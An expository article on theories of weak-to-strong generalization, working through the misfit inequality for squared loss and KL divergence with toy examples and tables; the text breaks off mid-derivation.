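# Why Strong Models Can Outperform Weak Supervisors: Representation and Misfit Theories

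## The setting: a weak supervisor, a strong student and a fixed representation

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model trained only on the outputs of a less capable model becomes more accurate than that model. The less capable model is the weak supervisor (many papers call it the teacher), and the more capable one is the strong student. Researchers study the effect partly to understand how models learn from flawed labels, and partly as a stand-in for an AI safety problem in which people may have to train systems on tasks that the systems handle better than the people judging them.

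Several theories trace the effect to the student's representation, the features a pretrained model computes from an input. In these theories, the features limit how much of the supervisor's error the student can reproduce.

### The training procedure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the standard setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For their language tasks, they split each dataset in half and trained a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on the first half with the true labels. The supervisor then predicted labels for the second half, as probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. They trained a much larger pretrained model, the student, on the second half using only those predictions as labels, and scored both models against true labels on a separate test set. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling for what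 weak training could achieve.

The supervisor and the student are trained on separate examples because the supervisor may have memorized the right answers to its own training examples, and labeling those would give the student nearly correct labels. On new inputs, the supervisor's labels include the mistakes it really makes. The theoretical versions keep this split. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), the supervisor learns from n labeled examples, and the student learns from m new inputs labeled only with the supervisor's predictions.

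In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, and GPT-4 under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically closed about half of the accuracy gap on language tasks. This is surprising because the training loss rewards agreement with the supervisor even where the supervisor is wrong. A student able to copy its supervisor should copy the mistakes too, and Burns and colleagues noted that with unlimited data, simply fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation. Larger students, trained on the same labels as smaller ones, also agreed less with the supervisor's errors.

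The argument for perfect imitation depends on the student being able to fit the weak labels, but under representation theories it cannot.

### Representation and head

A pretrained model turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, which make up its representation of that input. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses a student model with a hidden width of 768 to predict properties of molecules, so one can picture each molecule as a point with 768 coordinates. A head is the function that turns the features into an answer. The simplest kind, a linear head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

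*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) contrasts two common ways to adapt such a model to a task. Linear probing trains only the last linear layer and leaves the features frozen. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the features can change too.

Most of the theory assumes frozen features. One defense of this assumption is that people often train only the last layer. A more ambitious defense, made in both *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) and *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that fine-tuning a large pretrained model changes its weights so little that the model behaves like a linear head on fixed features. These features are the gradients of the model's output, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Researchers call this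 the kernel regime. If real fine-tuning stays in this regime, results about linear heads apply to it too. It may well not, since Burns and colleagues found that training on weak labels made the true answers easier to read off their students' final features with a linear probe.

### Functions as points, training as projection

Three letters cover most of what follows. The target f assigns the true answer to each input, g is the supervisor and s is the student after weak training. The usual measure of error is mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between two functions over random inputs X:

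‖g − f‖² = E[(g(X) − f(X))²]

The notation on the left denotes a squared distance. If we treat functions as points in a space, the mean squared error between two functions is exactly the squared distance between them.

Suppose there are only three molecules, A, B and C, all equally common, and each has a solubility score to predict. The student's representation gives A the features (1, 0) and gives both B and C the features (0, 1). A linear head can then produce any score for A and any score for B, but C always gets the same score as B.

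| | A | B | C | Mean squared error against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target f | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Supervisor g | 4 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Student s | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The student trains on the supervisor's row, without any true labels. It matches the supervisor's 4 for molecule A, which is wrong. It must give B and C the same number, and the best fit to the supervisor's 8 and 2 is 5, which is right.

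Each row can be treated as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The scores available to the student, those with equal second and third entries, form a plane. The supervisor's point lies above that plane, and training gives the student the nearest point on the plane, directly below. This nearest point is the projection of g. Real tasks have far more than three inputs, so the space has far more dimensions, but the same geometry applies. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) takes a student of this kind as its main case.

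The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's error, ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − f‖², which is 9 − 3 = 6 in the example. The misfit is the student's remaining error on the weak labels after training, ‖s − g‖². The student misses the supervisor's scores by 0, 3 and 3, so the misfit is (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6. The gain equals the misfit here because f, s and g form a right triangle with its right angle at s, so ‖g − f‖² = ‖s − f‖² + ‖s − g‖² by the Pythagorean theorem. Charikar and colleagues showed that under certain conditions the gain is always at least the misfit.

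One condition is realizability, which means that some head on the student's representation must reproduce the target exactly. In the toy case, the head with weights 1 and 5 does this. If the true scores were 1, 4 and 6, no head could match them, and a student trained on perfect labels would predict 1, 5 and 5, with an error of 2/3. If the true scores were 1, 8 and 2, the supervisor's error would be 3, but the student would still predict 4, 5 and 5, with an error of 9. The misfit would still be 6, but the gain would be −6, because the part of the supervisor's labels that the student could not fit would be correct.

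The other main condition is that the student picks its function from a convex class, a set that contains every weighted average of its members. Linear heads on frozen features form a convex class because a weighted average of two linear heads is also a linear head. For example, if one head outputs 4, 5, 5 and another outputs 2, 1, 1, a third head outputs their average, 3, 3, 3. The set of functions that a neural network can compute when all its weights are trainable is generally not convex, because the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any single network of the same size.

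Early stopping means ending training before the student has fitted the weak labels as closely as it could. Its effect is clearest when the student learns different components of the labels at different speeds. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) gives a model of this, in which the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component with speed ψ by time t. Suppose the labels have two unrelated components. One is the target, with size 1 and speed 1. The other is purely supervisor error, with size 2 and speed 0.01, so the supervisor's squared error is 4. At time 5 the student has learned 99% of the target and only 5% of the error, so its squared error is about 0.01. If training continues indefinitely, the student learns both components fully and its squared error rises to 4.

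The last measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the score that Burns and colleagues introduced. It divides the improvement over the supervisor by the largest improvement on offer:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a ceiling of 80% and a student at 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than the supervisor, and 1 means that training on weak labels worked as well as training on true ones. In the toy case, measured by reduction in error, the PGR is 6/9, or about 0.67. Because PGR is a ratio, it can be high even when the improvement is small. A student that improves on its supervisor by one point has a PGR of 1 if the ceiling is only one point above the supervisor.

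Researchers still use PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning published methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agent-designed methods that reweight, relabel or filter the weak labels. The agents' result therefore has little bearing on the theories discussed here, which mostly concern a student that trains on the labels as given.

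### The idea the theories share

The supervisor's errors in the toy case are +3 on molecule A, +3 on B and −3 on C. The student's features can express the error on A, so the student inherits it in full. Fitting the errors on B and C would require telling those two molecules apart, which the features cannot do, so the student does not reproduce them. Nearly every representation theory is a version of this account, which Li and Cai summarize by saying that the student inherits the error it can represent and may filter out the rest.

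So the supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine how useful its labels are. A second supervisor might predict 4, 8 and 8. Its mean squared error is also 9, but all of its error lies in the plane. The student therefore reproduces its predictions exactly, and the misfit and gain are both zero.

Dong and colleagues give a more natural example, in which two models identify the make of a car from a photograph. The supervisor relies on the body's design, while the student relies on the logo. Because of label noise in its training data, the supervisor learns some wrong associations between designs and makes. The resulting errors have almost nothing to do with logos, so they affect the student like random noise and average out over enough examples.

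For Charikar and colleagues, a model's strength lies in the quality of its representation rather than in its expressive power. This addresses an apparent tension in the explanation, which requires the stronger model to be unable to express certain things, even though a stronger model ought to be able to express more. When they gave both models too little pretraining data in a simulation, the simpler network learned the better representation, and the two models effectively swapped roles. A strong student in this sense has features that fit the task closely and can express little else. It is much less obvious whether the features of large language models are like that.

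Early stopping and limited data can also filter out the supervisor's errors. Oliveira and Paquette study an infinitely wide student that can reproduce its supervisor exactly, so its features exclude nothing and the whole gain comes from stopping training early. Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student the same class of functions and the same training rule as the supervisor, with no early stopping. The student can still outperform the supervisor because m examples confine its solution to an m-dimensional subspace, and for the right m that subspace keeps more of the signal than of the noise. "Cannot express the error" must therefore include cases where the student has not yet learned the error or has not seen enough data to learn it.

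### What each kind of evidence can establish

The exact inequalities are the most general results. They hold whatever the source of the supervisor's errors, but they express the gain in terms of the misfit, which can be measured only after the student has finished training. Predicting the gain in advance requires specifying how the supervisor learned, from how much data and with how much noise. Finite-sample analyses, high-dimensional analyses and random-feature models do this, but they rely on strong assumptions, usually linear models and well-behaved random features.

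Other theories change the setting. Some treat weak supervision as the transfer of a latent concept, a hidden variable such as a persona or a task that determines which of its possible behaviors a model shows. Others let the student's features develop during training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies a small nonlinear network that learns from a linear one. This is closer to full fine-tuning, though the data and the networks are still heavily simplified. An impossibility result can be proved with one explicit case in which two different targets fit all the unlabeled evidence but require opposite decisions. Such a case shows that no method can guarantee the right decision without true labels or further assumptions.

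Experiments on frozen representations meet several of the theorems' assumptions by design. Linear heads form a convex class, so agreement in these tests mostly indicates that the remaining assumptions, realizability and sufficient data, hold well enough. A clear failure would be more informative. In fully fine-tuned language models, convexity generally fails and the features may change during training. A theorem that assumes convexity and fixed features therefore guarantees nothing about these models, and a match between prediction and result is suggestive at best. Dong and colleagues, for example, point to experiments in which students gained less from supervisors that resembled them. Their theory predicts that pattern, but so does almost any account in which the student improves by disagreeing with its supervisor. A sharper test would vary the overlap between the two models' features while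 holding the supervisor's accuracy and the length of training fixed.

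## The misfit inequality for squared loss

The exact match between gain and misfit in the three-molecule example is a special case of an inequality that Charikar and colleagues proved in May 2024. With f for the target, g for the supervisor and s for the student, their Theorem 1 is:

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − g‖²

In words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. Squared quantities cannot be negative, so whenever the theorem applies, the student does at least as well as its supervisor, and the misfit is no larger than the supervisor's error.

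### The conditions

The theorem has four conditions:

- The student picks its head from a convex class.
- Some head in that class reproduces the target exactly (realizability).
- Training finds the head whose outputs are closest to the supervisor's over the whole population of inputs, not just over a sample.
- Squared loss measures both the fit to the weak labels and the error against the true ones.

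The convexity condition applies to the set of heads, so the network that computes the features can be arbitrarily nonlinear, provided it stays frozen. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which extends the argument to KL divergence, keeps this condition. The third condition assumes that a closest function exists. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, point out that this function exists and is unique if the convex class is also closed, meaning that it contains its limit points. Linear heads on finitely many features meet that requirement.

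None of the conditions restricts the supervisor. Its errors may be random, systematic or correlated with the target, and it does not have to be the weaker model.

### The proof

The proof starts from the supervisor's error and routes it through the student, writing g − f as (g − s) + (s − f). Squaring and averaging over inputs gives

‖g − f‖² = ‖s − f‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2E[(f − s)(s − g)]

The last term is the cross term. To prove the theorem, it is enough to show that this term is zero or positive, because dropping it then cannot increase the right side.

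To find the sign, move the student a small fraction t of the way toward the target. The new function is s + t(f − s), which is a weighted average of s and f. Realizability puts f in the student's class, and convexity then puts the average there as well. Training already chose the function in the class closest to the supervisor, so this move cannot bring the student any closer:

‖s + t(f − s) − g‖² ≥ ‖s − g‖²

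Expanding the left side gives

‖s − g‖² + 2t·E[(f − s)(s − g)] + t²‖f − s‖² ≥ ‖s − g‖²

Now cancel ‖s − g‖² from both sides and divide by t:

2E[(f − s)(s − g)] + t‖f − s‖² ≥ 0

This holds for every t between 0 and 1. As t approaches zero, the second term vanishes, so the cross term cannot be negative, which completes the proof.

The angle at s between the directions to the target and the supervisor is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from s toward the target would also bring the model closer to the supervisor, so training would not have stopped at s.

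When the student's class is a linear subspace, as it is for linear heads with no limit on their weights, moving the student directly away from the target also keeps it in the class. The same argument with a negative t then shows that the cross term cannot be positive either, so it is zero and the gain equals the misfit. In a general convex class, the student may lie on the boundary, where moving it away from the target would take it outside the class. The cross term can then be positive, and the gain can exceed the misfit.

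### An example in the plane

Let u and v be two features of the input, each with a mean square of 1, whose product has a mean of 0. The point (a, b) represents the function au + bv. The mean squared error between two functions is then the squared Euclidean distance between their points.

Suppose the target is (1, 0), the supervisor is (1.6, 0.8), and the student can express only points on the first axis. The supervisor's error is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.00. Training moves the student to the nearest point on the axis, which is (1.6, 0), so its error is 0.6² = 0.36. The misfit is 0.8² = 0.64, which equals the gain of 1.00 − 0.36. Training removes the supervisor's error along the second axis and leaves the error along the first unchanged.

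The table shows this case along with some variations. The supervisor is at (1.6, 0.8) throughout.

| Target | Points the student can express | Student | Supervisor error | Student error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | First axis | (1.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) | First axis from 0 to 1.2 | (1.2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| (1, 0.5) | First axis | (1.6, 0) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
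| (1, −0.5) | First axis | (1.6, 0) | 2.05 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| (1, 0) | Second axis | (0, 0.8) | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.56 | −0.64 |

In the second row, the class is convex but not a subspace. A cap keeps the student's weight at 1.2, which happens to be closer to the target, and the gain exceeds the misfit by 0.16.

The inequality can fail without convexity. Suppose the student could choose only between the points (1, 0) and (2.4, 0.8), one of which is the target, so realizability holds. The supervisor is at a squared distance of 1.00 from the target but only 0.64 from the other point, so training picks the other point, and the student's error is 2.60. A convex class would also contain the points in between, some of which are much closer to the supervisor than either end.

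### When the student cannot express the target

The third row breaks realizability by moving the target to (1, 0.5). The student receives the same labels, ends up at the same point and has the same misfit of 0.64. But the supervisor's error falls to 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45, while the student's is 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61, so the gain is −0.16. The student still removes the supervisor's entire 0.8 on the second axis, which was all error before the target moved but now includes a correct 0.5.

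This student would usually count as the stronger model, because training on true labels would bring it to (1, 0), where its error is 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the supervisor. But when it trains on the supervisor's labels, its error exceeds the supervisor's.

For linear subspaces, an exact formula covers all of these cases. Any function splits into a part inside the student's subspace and a part outside it, and the two parts are at right angles. Let e = g − f be the supervisor's error. The student is the inside part of g, which is the inside part of f plus the inside part of e. It therefore differs from the target in two ways: it has the inside part of e, which it should not have, and it lacks the outside part of f. By the Pythagorean theorem,

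student error = ‖e inside‖² + ‖f outside‖²

supervisor error = ‖e inside‖² + ‖e outside‖²

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

gain = ‖e outside‖² − ‖f outside‖²

Li and Cai state this identity for any fixed supervisor. The student removes the supervisor's error outside the student's subspace, but also loses the part of the target that lies there. In the third row of the table, the supervisor's error outside the subspace is 0.3 and the target's component outside it is 0.5, so the gain is 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16.

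The student beats its supervisor only if the supervisor's outside error is larger than the target's outside part, ‖f outside‖². The student would still have an error of ‖f outside‖² if it trained on unlimited true labels, so its error can't be lower than that with any supervisor. Under realizability, ‖f outside‖² is zero, and the PGR, measured in squared error, is the share of the supervisor's error that lies outside the student's subspace. That share is 64% in the first row of the table.

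In the identity, the misfit is ‖f outside + e outside‖², the squared size of everything in the supervisor's labels that the student could not fit. It combines the part of the target that the student misses with the supervisor's error that the student avoids. The misfit overstates the gain if the supervisor has learned some of what the student cannot express, as one would expect of any decent supervisor trained on true labels. In the fourth row, the supervisor errs in the opposite direction from the missing part of the target, and the gain is more than twice the misfit.

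The identity depends on training being an exact projection. Li and Cai show that no other linear training rule splits the student's error this way for every target and supervisor. Their counterexample is a student that always outputs half of its label. If the target is 1 and the supervisor is perfect, the student outputs 0.5 and its error is 0.25, even though it could have expressed the target. If the supervisor wrongly outputs 2, the student outputs 1, which is correct. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and early stopping both shrink the student's outputs similarly, so the guarantee of Theorem 1 does not cover either method, even when the target is realizable.

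### Approximate realizability and finite data

Real students rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Charikar and colleagues proved a second version that tolerates two departures. The best head on the student's features may miss the target by a mean squared error of ε, and the student may train on only n weakly labeled inputs. If all the functions involved have bounded outputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

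‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − g‖² + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

Here C measures the complexity of the class of heads, and O(·) hides constant factors. All three corrections vanish as the student's features improve and the data grow. The rate matters because the inequality guarantees no gain if a correction is larger than the misfit.

The square root of ε comes from a detour in the proof. Since the target is no longer in the class, Charikar and colleagues apply the argument for Theorem 1 to the best available head, h, and then use the triangle inequality to replace h with the target. The triangle inequality holds for distances but not for squared distances, so squaring it produces products of distances. With unlimited data, the full correction is

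2ε + 2√(ε × supervisor error) + 2√(ε × ‖s − h‖²)

In the plane, a target at (1, 0.1) gives ε = 0.01. The correction is about 0.32, so the bound guarantees a gain of about 0.32, while the true gain is 0.48. For a target at (1, 0.5), the correction is about 1.77, so the bound guarantees only that the student's error is at most 1.58. The student's actual error is 0.61, which is higher than the supervisor's 0.45.

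A more direct argument does better. In the cross term, split f − s into (f − h) and (h − s). The part with h − s cannot be negative, by the proof of Theorem 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an average product by the sizes of its two factors, keeps the other part above −√(ε × misfit). So for any convex class and unlimited data,

gain ≥ misfit − 2√(ε × misfit)

This gives exactly 0.48 for the target at (1, 0.1) and −0.16 for the one at (1, 0.5). No better guarantee is possible from ε and the misfit alone. Li and Cai prove that if we know only that the target lies within √ε of the student's subspace, the gain can be anywhere from misfit − 2√(ε × misfit) to misfit + 2√(ε × misfit).

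The constants in Theorem 2 are loose, but the error term does scale with the square root of ε, so the guaranteed gain can shrink substantially even when the target is nearly realizable. With ε = 0.01 and a misfit of 0.64, the guaranteed gain is a quarter smaller than in the realizable case. It disappears once ε reaches a quarter of the misfit.

The fourth roots come from training on a finite sample. With n inputs, standard learning theory ensures that the student fits the supervisor at most about √(C/n) worse than an ideal student with unlimited data. By the argument behind Theorem 1, the squared distance between the two students is also at most about √(C/n), so the distance is at most about (C/n)^¼. This distance enters the final bound through another cross term. If C/n is 1/10,000, the correction is 0.1 before constants, and halving the correction takes 16 times as much data.

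This is probably far too pessimistic for linear heads. For ridge regression, Li and Cai bound the corresponding distance by a term that scales as the square root of d/n, where d is the effective number of features. When d/n is 1/10,000, that term is 0.01 rather than 0.1, again ignoring constants.

The corrections can still be large in practice. In one of Charikar and colleagues' tests on molecules, the supervisor's error minus the misfit averaged −0.89, even though a squared error can't be negative. The student's actual error was 1.39, so the corrections had to account for a difference of about 2.28.

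### Does the inequality explain the gain?

The theorem shows that under realizability, when the target is within the student's reach, any disagreement with the supervisor that remains after training can only help. This is not obvious in advance, because a student could be wrong to disagree. Charikar and colleagues describe such misfit as only ever "in the correct direction".

The theorem does not establish that there will be any misfit. As Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge, a student that can copy its supervisor exactly has no misfit and no gain. The theorem takes the failure to imitate as given and shows how much the student benefits from it. Calling this a mechanism would be misleading, because the mechanism has to come from whatever keeps the supervisor's errors out of the student's features.

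The theorem also implies that adding features to a student's linear head cannot increase its gain if the head can already express the target, because extra features can only shrink the misfit, and the gain shrinks with it. If the student in the plane could use both axes, it would copy the supervisor and gain nothing. The ideal student would have a single feature proportional to the target. This is consistent with the finding that larger pretrained models gain more, since a larger model usually has different features rather than the same ones plus extras, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that finding. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism, that earlier misfit results assume the student can express the target and never show why a larger student should be necessary.

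Outside the realizable case, a large misfit may only mean that the student is bad. The student in the last row of the table can express only the second axis, which is useless for this target. Its misfit is 2.56, four times that of the good student, and it does worse than its supervisor by 0.64. If the supervisor is perfect, any misfit is a loss. Charikar and colleagues saw nearly this pattern when they swapped the two models' roles in simulation, with misfit tracking how much accuracy the student lost.

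Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that the misfit was consistently larger than the gain in their tests on text and images, and they attributed much of the difference to a failure of realizability. Gain and misfit matched more closely when they scored both models against the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, instead of the true labels. This is good evidence for their diagnosis, but the new score no longer measures error against the true labels. In the plane, the equivalent change is to score the third row of the table against (1, 0) instead of the true target (1, 0.5). The gain becomes 0.64, equal to the misfit, because the new score penalizes the supervisor for being right about something the student cannot express.

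Xu and colleagues try to remove the restrictive conditions altogether. They treat the supervisor and the student as random, since both depend on random data and training, and prove an inequality for their average errors that requires neither convexity nor realizability. For squared loss it is

average student error ≤ average supervisor error − average misfit + residual

The residual depends on the posterior mean teacher. Many different supervisors could have produced the same student, and the posterior mean teacher is the average of their predictions, weighted by how likely each supervisor is given that student. The residual is twice the student's root-mean-square error multiplied by its root-mean-square distance from this average. If the student matches the posterior mean teacher, the residual is zero, and the average gain equals the average misfit.

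The drawback of dropping the conditions is that the residual can easily be larger than the misfit. In the first row of the table there is only one possible supervisor, so the average is that supervisor, and the residual is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The misfit is 0.64, so this inequality cannot guarantee any gain, whereas Theorem 1 gives the correct gain of 0.64. It is also normally impossible to compute the posterior mean teacher, although an average of several supervisors can stand in for it.

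Xu and colleagues show that the residual can vanish by analyzing a linear supervisor with random weights and a ridge student built on random features. The student has fewer weakly labeled examples, n, than there are input dimensions, d. As the student grows much wider than the input, the residual goes to zero and the misfit falls toward B(1 − n/d), where B is the variance of each of the supervisor's weights. A sufficiently wide student is therefore guaranteed to outperform the supervisor, but this limit on the misfit keeps the gain from increasing indefinitely with width.

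This gives student size a role that it lacks in Theorem 1, but the example is unusual. Under its assumptions, the average supervisor's predictions shrink toward zero as the dimension grows, while the random variation between supervisors stays at size B. The supervisor's labels therefore become almost pure noise. The student improves on them by reproducing only a fraction n/d of that noise, and a model that always predicted zero would do better than both the supervisor and the student.

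## Misfit results for classification and other losses

Squared error suits tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting solubility. Most language model tasks are classification tasks, where the model outputs a set of probabilities and the usual loss is cross-entropy. In January 2025, Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the misfit inequality to losses of this kind. Their theorem requires a training loss that compares the student with the supervisor in the reverse of the usual order. It also doesn't directly cover ordinary classification heads, which don't form a convex class.

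### Bregman divergences

A Bregman divergence is a measure of error built from a strictly convex function ψ, one whose graph curves upward everywhere. To compare x with y, draw the tangent to the graph at y, follow it to x, and measure how far below the graph it ends up:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

This is zero when x equals y and positive otherwise. With ψ(x) = x², the formula reduces to (x − y)², the squared error. With ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), it reduces to the KL divergence between two probabilities of the answer "yes":

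KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Unlike squared error, KL depends on the order of its arguments. KL(0.9‖0.5) is 0.37, while KL(0.5‖0.9) is 0.51. Cross-entropy equals KL plus the entropy of the first argument, which measures how uncertain that argument is. When the true probabilities come first, the entropy is the same for every model, so lowering KL lowers cross-entropy by the same amount.

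The expansion behind the squared-loss proof has a counterpart for every Bregman divergence:

D(f, g) = D(f, s) + D(s, g) + (f − s)(ψ′(s) − ψ′(g))

The last term is again the cross term. For KL, ψ′(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p.

### The misfit theorem for KL

Let s be the member of a closed convex class with the smallest average D(s, g), and let f be any other member. The generalized Pythagorean inequality states that, averaged over inputs,

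D(f, g) ≥ D(f, s) + D(s, g)

The proof uses the same short step from s toward f as for squared loss. Along that step, D(s, g) changes at a rate equal to the average of (f − s)(ψ′(s) − ψ′(g)). This average is the cross term, so the cross term can't be negative.

If the target is realizable, f can be the target itself, and rearranging gives the theorem of Mulgund and Pabbaraju: the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. For classification, their corollary is

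E[CE(f, s)] ≤ E[CE(f, g)] − E[KL(s‖g)]

where CE is cross-entropy. They also cover a student that only nearly minimizes the training loss, at the cost of an extra error that vanishes as the fit improves. The supervisor's probabilities must lie strictly between 0 and 1. KL(s‖g) is infinite if the supervisor rules out an answer that the student considers possible, so hard yes-or-no labels won't work.

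In an example with a single input, the true probability of "yes" is 0.9 and the supervisor gives 0.6. The student can output anything from 0.7 to 0.95, a convex class that includes the truth. The closest it can get to the supervisor is 0.7. The supervisor's error is KL(0.9‖0.6) = 0.226 and the student's is KL(0.9‖0.7) = 0.116, so the gain is 0.110. The misfit is KL(0.7‖0.6) = 0.022, well below the gain, so the bound holds. The other 0.088 of the gain is the cross term, which is positive because the student's output is at the edge of its class.

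Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved the same inequality and added a version for n weakly labeled examples. In that version, the sampling corrections shrink like 1/√n, faster than the fourth-root rate that Charikar and colleagues obtained for squared loss. The faster rate is doubtful because one step of the proof assumes that the log-ratio between the ideal student and the trained one has the same sign on every input, which isn't true in general. Without that step, the argument gives only the fourth-root rate.

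### Why the order matters

Ordinary training minimizes KL(g‖s), with the supervisor's label first. This is forward KL. The theorem needs reverse KL, KL(s‖g), with the student's output first.

In the example above, both orders lead the student to 0.7. With two inputs, they can lead to different predictions. Suppose inputs A and B are equally common and have the same student features, so the student must give both the same probability. The supervisor gives 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. Forward KL makes the student average the two probabilities, to 0.3, while reverse KL makes it average their log-odds, to a probability of 0.25. The table shows the results for two possible values of the true probability, which is the same for A and B in each case. Errors are KL divergences with the truth as the first argument, and the misfit is the remaining training loss.

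| Truth | Training loss | Student | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.30 | 0.184 | 0.116 | 0.068 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.25 | 0.184 | 0.072 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | Forward KL | 0.30 | 0.255 | 0.087 | 0.168 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | Reverse KL | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With reverse KL, the gain equals the misfit regardless of the true target. In the first row, the inequality fails under forward KL even though the class is convex and the target is realizable.

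The proof fails at the step toward the target. Under forward KL, the condition that this step can't reduce the loss becomes

E[(f − s)(s − g)/(s(1 − s))] ≥ 0

The cross term contains the difference in log-odds between s and g, which (s − g)/(s(1 − s)) approximates only to first order. The difference and its approximation always have the same sign on a single input, but the approximation errors can add up over several inputs, as in the first row, where the cross term is −0.050. Yao and colleagues trace the problem to the same kind of error, a Taylor remainder whose sign they can't determine, and conclude that forward KL needs an additional assumption.

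Forward training keeps a weaker guarantee. If the class of probability functions is convex and contains the target, the student's error can't exceed the supervisor's. The condition at the forward optimum is E[Σ fⱼgⱼ/sⱼ] ≤ 1, where j runs over the possible answers. The gain is −E[Σ fⱼ log(gⱼ/sⱼ)]. By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so the gain is at least −log E[Σ fⱼgⱼ/sⱼ], which is zero or more. However, this guarantee doesn't link the size of the gain to the size of the misfit.

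The link holds again if we also reverse the order in which we measure error. In the first row, KL(g‖f) averages 0.255 and KL(s‖f) is 0.154. The difference, 0.102, equals the misfit. This works because forward KL is a Bregman divergence between log-odds, with ψ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) and the student as the first argument. Mulgund and Pabbaraju include it among their examples, and their theorem then applies to any class that is convex in log-odds. The drawback is that it controls KL(s‖f), which is rarely the quantity of interest and is infinite whenever the true probability is 0 or 1 and the student's is not.

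There are two exact results. Reverse training on a class that is convex in probabilities controls the usual cross-entropy error, and forward training on a class that is convex in log-odds controls the reverse cross-entropy error.

### Averaging logistic heads

The standard classification head is logistic, meaning it computes log-odds as a linear function of the features and converts them to a probability. The set of such heads is convex in log-odds but not in probabilities. For example, on three inputs with a single feature equal to −1, 0 and 1, one logistic head gives probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives 0.9 on all three. Their averages are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with log-odds of 0, 0.85 and 2.20. These log-odds don't rise in equal steps, so no single logistic head can produce the averages.

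Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training k logistic heads together on the same frozen representation and using a weighted average of their probabilities as the student's output. With enough heads, these averages fill in the missing functions. The inequality then holds up to an error of order 1/√k for two classes and √(c/k) for c classes.

The ideal student may be an average of a huge number of heads, so the proof approximates it by drawing k of them at random, in proportion to their weights, and averaging those. The expected training loss of this smaller average is worse than the ideal by at most a constant divided by k. The final error depends on differences in log-probabilities, which the proof bounds by a quantity proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

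The constant is very large. It depends on ρ, the average over inputs of the largest value of 1/probability that any head can produce. If probabilities can fall to 0.01 on every input, ρ is 100. With two classes and k = 100, the value Mulgund and Pabbaraju used in their text and image experiments, the main error term in the proof is then about 71, while a model that always answers 50–50 has a cross-entropy of only 0.69. The theorem shows that averaging works in the limit, but it guarantees nothing at k = 100. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their measured results were much tighter than the theorem suggests.

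Averaging also makes training harder. Fitting one logistic head with ordinary cross-entropy is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum, but fitting the average with reverse KL is not convex.

These results cover only the loss, so none of them guarantees better accuracy. Suppose the answer is "yes" for 55% of inputs like A and 55% of inputs like B, and the student again can't tell A from B. The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. Training with reverse KL leads the student to give 0.4 for both, which cuts the average error from 0.392 to 0.046. But the student now answers "no" every time and is right 45% of the time, while the supervisor, which answered "yes" on A and "no" on B, was right 50% of the time. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that loss and accuracy usually do improve together.

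### Dropping convexity

Xu and colleagues take a different approach that needs no convex class. The previous section described their result for squared loss. The general version starts from the same three-term expansion as the misfit theorem but averages it over all the supervisors that could have led to a given student. The posterior mean teacher ḡ is now the prediction for which ψ′(ḡ) equals the average of ψ′(g) over those supervisors. When the error is KL with the truth first, this means averaging the supervisors' log-odds. The result is an exact identity:

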